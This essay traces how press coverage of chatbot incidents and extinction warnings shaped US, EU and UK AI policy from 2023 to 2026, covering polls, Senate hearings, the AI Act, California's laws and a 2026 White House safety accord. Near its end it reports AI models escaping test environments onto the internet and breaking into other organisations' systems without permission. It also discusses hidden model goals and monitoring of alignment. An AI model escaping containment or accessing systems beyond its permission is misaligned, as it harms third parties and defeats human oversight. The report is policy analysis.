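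Hearing the argument for extinction directly can raise concern, at least for an evening. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt they should agree with the speaker. The study is small, but it suggests that the easiest people to persuade are those new to the subject, as most newspaper readers were in early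 2023.

Long-running polls can't separate the effects of the two kinds of story. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Sydney, the Belgian suicide, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came between those surveys, as did many people's first use of a chatbot. The share then stayed between 50% and 52% up to June 2026, a period that included the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Those later stories apparently didn't add to general unease, though they may have changed what people were uneasy about.

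### How the wording of a poll ranks the worries

By late 2026 Americans were worried about both kinds of risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The poll followed a month of prominent warnings about AI, so concern may have been unusually high. In the same poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as the 55% in Quinnipiac's March poll. That share should have fallen more if the warnings had distracted people from everyday harm. Two polls six months apart are weak evidence, but they agree with the experiments.

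In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) concludes from the 73% that most Americans believe AI might threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if "might" is taken literally, since the question asks about concern over a possibility, and someone who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably be very concerned. Other wordings produce much lower figures. YouGov asked whether people were concerned that a technology "will" cause the end of the human race. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that asked whether AI was likely to cause extinction.

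| What people were asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely | Jain |
| The two most important issues | 6% named AI | Jain |

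These polls differed in dates and samples as well as wording. Roser leaves out surveys that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. One such survey found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were also volunteers, so their average level of worry is a poor guide to the public's, though this is less of a problem when comparing groups.

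When a poll asks about each danger separately, people can say they worry about all of them. In the YouGov survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about privacy, twice as many as were concerned about the end of the human race. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Present and future dangers therefore ranked about equally in that poll. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the headline on the same story mentioned human control but not protecting workers.

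Making people choose between two risks ranks their concerns more clearly, but the ranking depends on the options. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. When a Quinnipiac University poll made people choose, 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents, while 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity. The second option includes a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, so the result doesn't show that people were more concerned about near-term harm. Offering "job losses" or "harm to children" as the alternative would have revealed more about the dispute of 2023.

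Polls also differ in whether they let people avoid taking sides. In Pew's 2026 survey, 37% chose the middle option, equally concerned and excited. The survey researcher Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that around a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions when they can. Statements usually get more support when people can only agree or disagree. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, according to Kestin and Soares. But only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in 2024, so who is asked can matter as much as the wording.

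The survey question behind Jain's 6% is the closest equivalent to McCombs and Shaw's question about which issues mattered most. A quarter of the voters in that survey thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't put AI among their top two issues. Fear of extinction can hardly have pushed privacy or chatbot safety down voters' list of priorities when so few of them listed AI at all.

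## What governments acted on, from 2023 to 2026

Few voters list AI among their main concerns, but from the spring of 2023 governments acted on it, sometimes within days of a news story. Four events in late March of that year were close enough together to provide a rough test of what moved officials. ChatGPT exposed some users' data on 20 March, the pause letter was dated 22 March, La Libre reported the Belgian suicide on 28 March, and the Garante restricted ChatGPT on 30 March.

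### Eleven days in March 2023

| Event | Main framing | Who could act | First official response | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data leak | Privacy breach | Data protection authorities | Italy's order, though none of its complaints concerned the leak | A fine partly for not reporting the leak, which a court annulled in 2026 |
| Pause letter | Loss of control | Nobody with a clear power to halt training | An appeal from UNESCO on 30 March for governments to adopt its AI ethics principles | None |
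| Belgian suicide report | Harm to a vulnerable user | EU legislators | A Belgian working group on the draft AI Act | None traceable to the case |
| Italian order | Unlawful use of personal data | The Garante | A task force of European data protection authorities on 13 April | Nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI said it had met by 28 April |

Press coverage alone was not enough to make governments act on the pause letter. The letter was world news, and on 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act answered it with an open letter. They disagreed with some of its more alarmist statements but accepted that powerful AI needed political attention, and they asked for a world summit. No government imposed a pause, because no authority in Europe or the United States had an obvious power to stop a company from training a model.

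Existing legal power predicts the results better. Italy's Garante could already give OpenAI orders, and within a month it had got the company to add a privacy notice, an opt-out form and a question about users' ages. The suicide plainly moved Belgium's government, but Belgium could not change EU law alone.

The Garante's legal power explains what it did, but it had held that power for the whole four months since ChatGPT's launch. The news changed in March, and the order mentions that news at the start, so coverage helps to explain the timing. Data protection authorities elsewhere in the EU had the same law and saw the same headlines, but none of them restricted ChatGPT. The Garante's own readiness to act therefore mattered too, and it had already acted against Replika in February.

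Four events can't support a much stronger conclusion, partly because they affected one another. The leak helped prompt the order, and the Future of Life Institute used the Belgian death to defend its letter.

### The Senate hearings of May and July 2023

The United States had no general privacy law like the GDPR, and Congress began with hearings. On 16 May a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and IBM executive Christina Montgomery. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), is mostly about near-term harm. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading words that ChatGPT had written. He listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes, and said the loss of huge numbers of jobs was perhaps "the biggest nightmare".

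He also quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Marcus then told the senators that he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that they should find out what was. A memo by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) summarized the committee's concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, consumer privacy, and economic and job security.

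Marcus was the witness who brought up chatbot mishaps. He mentioned the false accusation against Jonathan Turley, without naming him, and argued more broadly that if chatbots make up evidence, anyone can deny real evidence, and juries will not know what to believe. He said that an open-source model "seems to have played a role" in a suicide. This was more careful than many of the headlines about the Belgian case, and he was right that the model was open-source. In his third example, a chatbot advised a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man. Although Marcus had signed the pause letter, he used all three incidents to argue that current systems were unreliable and needed independent testing before release.

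The tone had changed by the second hearing, ten weeks later on 25 July. The Center for AI Safety had released its extinction statement in the meantime, and all three witnesses, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed it. In the hearing record, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal says that people kept telling him AI was "scary", and that "the science fiction image" of a machine out of control held their attention. He then talked about human extinction himself.

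This looks like agenda setting, with the warnings of that spring reaching Senator Blumenthal through his constituents. But he also said that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced those fears, and his subcommittee had chosen the witnesses. He thought his own cloned voice had frightened people too, so some of the alarm may have started at his hearing.

The hearing also covered subjects other than extinction. Blumenthal's first question was about elections. Senator Josh Hawley listed workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities. He submitted only one document for the record, a *Wall Street Journal* article about the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT had taken on human workers. Amodei divided the risks into short-term ones such as bias and privacy, medium-term misuse, and long-term threats to humanity from autonomous models. He focused on misuse, warning that within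 two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised the discussion of existential risk and noted that privacy, misinformation and jobs also came up.

### How Russell used Sydney

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) made the fullest use of press stories. In his footnotes, Russell cites newspaper reports on the lawyers who cited invented cases, Turley, Brian Hood and Mark Walters. He also cites an Australian report on Replika users who had lost their companions to a software update, and he quotes Sydney's declarations of love to Kevin Roose at length.

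Russell used the transcript of Roose's conversation to argue that a far more capable system with unknown goals might be impossible to control. People choose their words to serve goals, such as winning an argument or an election, or finding a spouse. A model that learns to imitate their words may learn those goals too, as "modes" that something in a conversation can switch on. Russell suggested that Roose's conversation had activated a "marry me" goal. Nobody can read a model's goals from its internal workings, so nobody knows which others it has learned.

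Russell's argument is better than calling Sydney a warning shot because it proposes a mechanism. He also told the senators that consciousness was beside the point and that competence was the danger. But the transcript is weak evidence of lasting goals. Russell lists garden rakes among the subjects that failed to distract the chatbot, but omits that it gave Roose useful advice about rakes before returning to romance. Behavior that comes and goes with the conversation fits Sean McGregor's comparison with improvised comedy equally well. Russell claimed only that models "may be" forming objectives, and the transcript doesn't support a stronger claim.

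Russell's proposals covered both kinds of risk with one rule. A company would have to withdraw any system that defamed real people, broke into other computers, copied itself or helped terrorists build biological weapons. He expected the rule to force developers to research how to make AI predictable, which would also help control more powerful systems later. In 2023 most people who said the two causes were compatible did not explain how, but Russell described how a law against chatbot defamation might reduce the risk of catastrophe. However, a company could satisfy the rule on defamation without learning anything about control, by using a crude filter like the one OpenAI used to make ChatGPT break off at Turley's name.

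Congress did not adopt the rule. Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal protection that social media companies have, but it expired when that Congress ended. In December the Senate devoted one of its nine private AI forums to "doomsday scenarios". The other eight covered subjects such as work, elections, privacy and national security. Russell (2023) reused parts of his July testimony in his submission to the "doomsday" forum, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*.

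### The executive order, Bletchley and the AI Act

The measures that governments did adopt, or nearly adopted, vary a great deal in legal force.

| Measure | Date | Legal force | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Binding on agencies, with a reporting duty for some developers; revoked in January 2025 | Both kinds |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | None | Mainly catastrophic |
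| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | 2024 | Binding | Both kinds |
| California's SB 1047 | September 2024 | Vetoed | Catastrophic |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Binding | Catastrophic |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | Mainly catastrophic |

None of the first five texts names a chatbot mishap as a reason for its rules.

Biden's order had eight policy sections. Seven covered competition, workers, civil rights, consumers and patients, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and relations with other countries. The other, on safety and security, contained most of the provisions on catastrophic risk. Far more sections dealt with near-term harm, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive". But the security section was more important than a count of sections suggests, because it placed the order's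 main direct demand on AI companies. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. This requirement was aimed at models that might help with weapons or cyberattacks, or evade human control.

Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had been impressed by fake images of himself and his dog, voice cloning, and the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI. Russell had cited the same film to the Senate as an example of what people get wrong about the subject. Reed's account is an anecdote, but it suggests that a film and a few demonstrations can reach a president at least as easily as a news story.

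The British government's summit at Bletchley Park, two days after the order, comes closest to what critics of extinction talk had feared. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered misuse that threatens global safety, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them better. That division of labour is reasonable, because the harm from a biased hiring program can stay within one country, unlike a pandemic. But international summits are rare, and this one dealt mostly with catastrophic risk. Its declaration was not binding, so near-term harms got less room on the programme but lost no legal protection.

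The press had some part in this. Price notes that existential risk had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the summit. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, read out the extinction statement in her annual speech to the Parliament. That shows the statement's influence, but it is harder to say what press coverage added. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared.

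EU lawmakers were adding rules for language models to the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, but a chatbot has no single use. Russell was mostly right when he told the Senate that the EU had needed "an entirely new section" because nobody had such models in view when the drafting began. But the member states had already been discussing general-purpose AI for a year when they agreed to add it to their version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The plan to regulate it therefore came before Sydney, the leak and the Belgian case. ChatGPT's popularity made the subject urgent and led to much more detailed rules.

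The final act requires makers of all general-purpose models to document the model, inform businesses that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These additional duties cover both near-term and catastrophic harms, because the act's preamble counts bias, disinformation and harm to privacy as systemic risks, along with weapons, loss of control and self-copying models.

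### California's two bills

SB 1047 addressed only catastrophic harms. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that its coverage was based only on a model's size and cost, which might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models caused harm. In the 30 days before the veto, he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including some on deepfakes and the labelling of AI content.

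That record suggests that politicians sign laws more readily when voters have seen the harm involved. But the large AI companies also had far more to lose from SB 1047 than from a labeling rule, and several of them campaigned against it.

Newsom signed a less demanding successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, through weapons, crimes by an unsupervised AI, or a model that escapes control. Probably none of the mishaps of 2022 to 2024 would have qualified. One teenager's death, in which a chatbot played a part, falls far below the threshold of 50, and California addressed that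 danger two weeks later in its companion chatbot law, passed in the same session.

Concern about near-term harm may even have cleared the way for SB 53, though by accident. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium could have blocked or discouraged laws on catastrophic risk as well, but the Senate removed it in July. K-12 Dive reports that opponents had argued the pause would threaten children's safety online. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules. He told them to exempt child safety protections but gave laws like SB 53 no such exemption, which separated the two issues.

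### From revocation to the White House accord

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, including its provisions on both civil rights and dangerous models. His administration described such rules as barriers to American leadership in AI, an objection that applies to both sets of provisions.

In 2026 US policy moved part of the way back. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let officials examine new models before release for risks to cybersecurity and national security. An executive order followed on 2 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) gives the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership.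 The government kept the review framework that supports the order confidential, and in September a coalition asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the December announcement lists as SpaceX.

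*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord asks for four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to verify it again, and have independent directors oversee all of this. The risks Mascellino lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in ways nobody intended. The list does not include privacy, false statements or companion chatbots.

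The White House's accord with the AI industry has no legal force, though Trump told reporters it was morally binding. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) describes the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

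On 3 December the administration's task force and the six companies agreed on dates, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and other outlets reported. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The new promises are more specific than an earlier voluntary set that seven companies made to Biden, which Blumenthal called "unspecific and unenforceable" in July 2023.

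### Other explanations

Lobbying explains why these measures have gaps better than it explains why they exist. The large companies that fought SB 1047 accepted or tolerated the lighter SB 53. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the AI Act's binding rules on general-purpose models with self-regulation, which suited Europe's own developers. Campaigners also lobbied. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and the Future of Life Institute had been pressing the EU since 2021 to cover general-purpose AI.

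Some experts advised governments directly and had little need of the press. Russell told the Senate that he was taking part in five international efforts to regulate AI, including the EU's, where he had advised the early drafting team. Others reached governments through the press. In his testimony, Russell quoted an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay by the investor Ian Hogarth, who wanted to slow the race to "God-like AI". Two months later, Sunak's government put Hogarth in charge of its new AI taskforce. The essay may have got him the job, or, since he already knew many people in the field, it may only have publicized opinions that officials had already heard from him.

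Rivalry with China helps explain why American measures so often concern security. Amodei's first recommendation in July 2023 was to protect the supply of advanced chips and keep the technology away from hostile actors. The same rivalry worked against regulation in January 2025.

Growing capability is the best explanation for the change in 2026. The administration that revoked Biden's order was still in office and still disliked regulation. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI had barely changed since 2023, according to Pew's polls. But the models had become much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, roughly on the schedule that Amodei had given for biology. Another possible explanation is that the White House wanted to calm people down, since the accord came in the same month as a wave of widely read extinction warnings.

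### How far press influence can be shown

The Italian order remains the clearest case, while the Senate record is more ambiguous. Hawley said in May 2023 that the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Russell urged the senators to act while AI still held "our collective attention". Both men credited attention with making policy possible, but some 100 million people had tried ChatGPT by then, so that attention did not have to come from press coverage.

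Particular mishaps had less visible influence. No senator named one in an opening statement at either hearing, though Blumenthal brought up Congress's failure to regulate social media at both. Marcus and Russell supplied the chatbot stories, but both had worried about AI for years, so the stories were examples of concerns they already held. Laws rarely cite newspapers, so the absence of these stories from the final texts is weak evidence that they had no influence. Drafts, officials' diaries and emails would be better sources.

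The accord's clause on unintended hacking is the closest match between an incident and a rule on catastrophic risk. Mascellino connects it to disclosures by three of the companies that signed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. The timing and wording fit, but they don't prove that the incidents led to the clause. In February 2023 Roose had reassured his readers that Sydney could write about hacking computers but could not do it. By 2026 models had hacked computers, and the public learned of it largely from the companies that made them.
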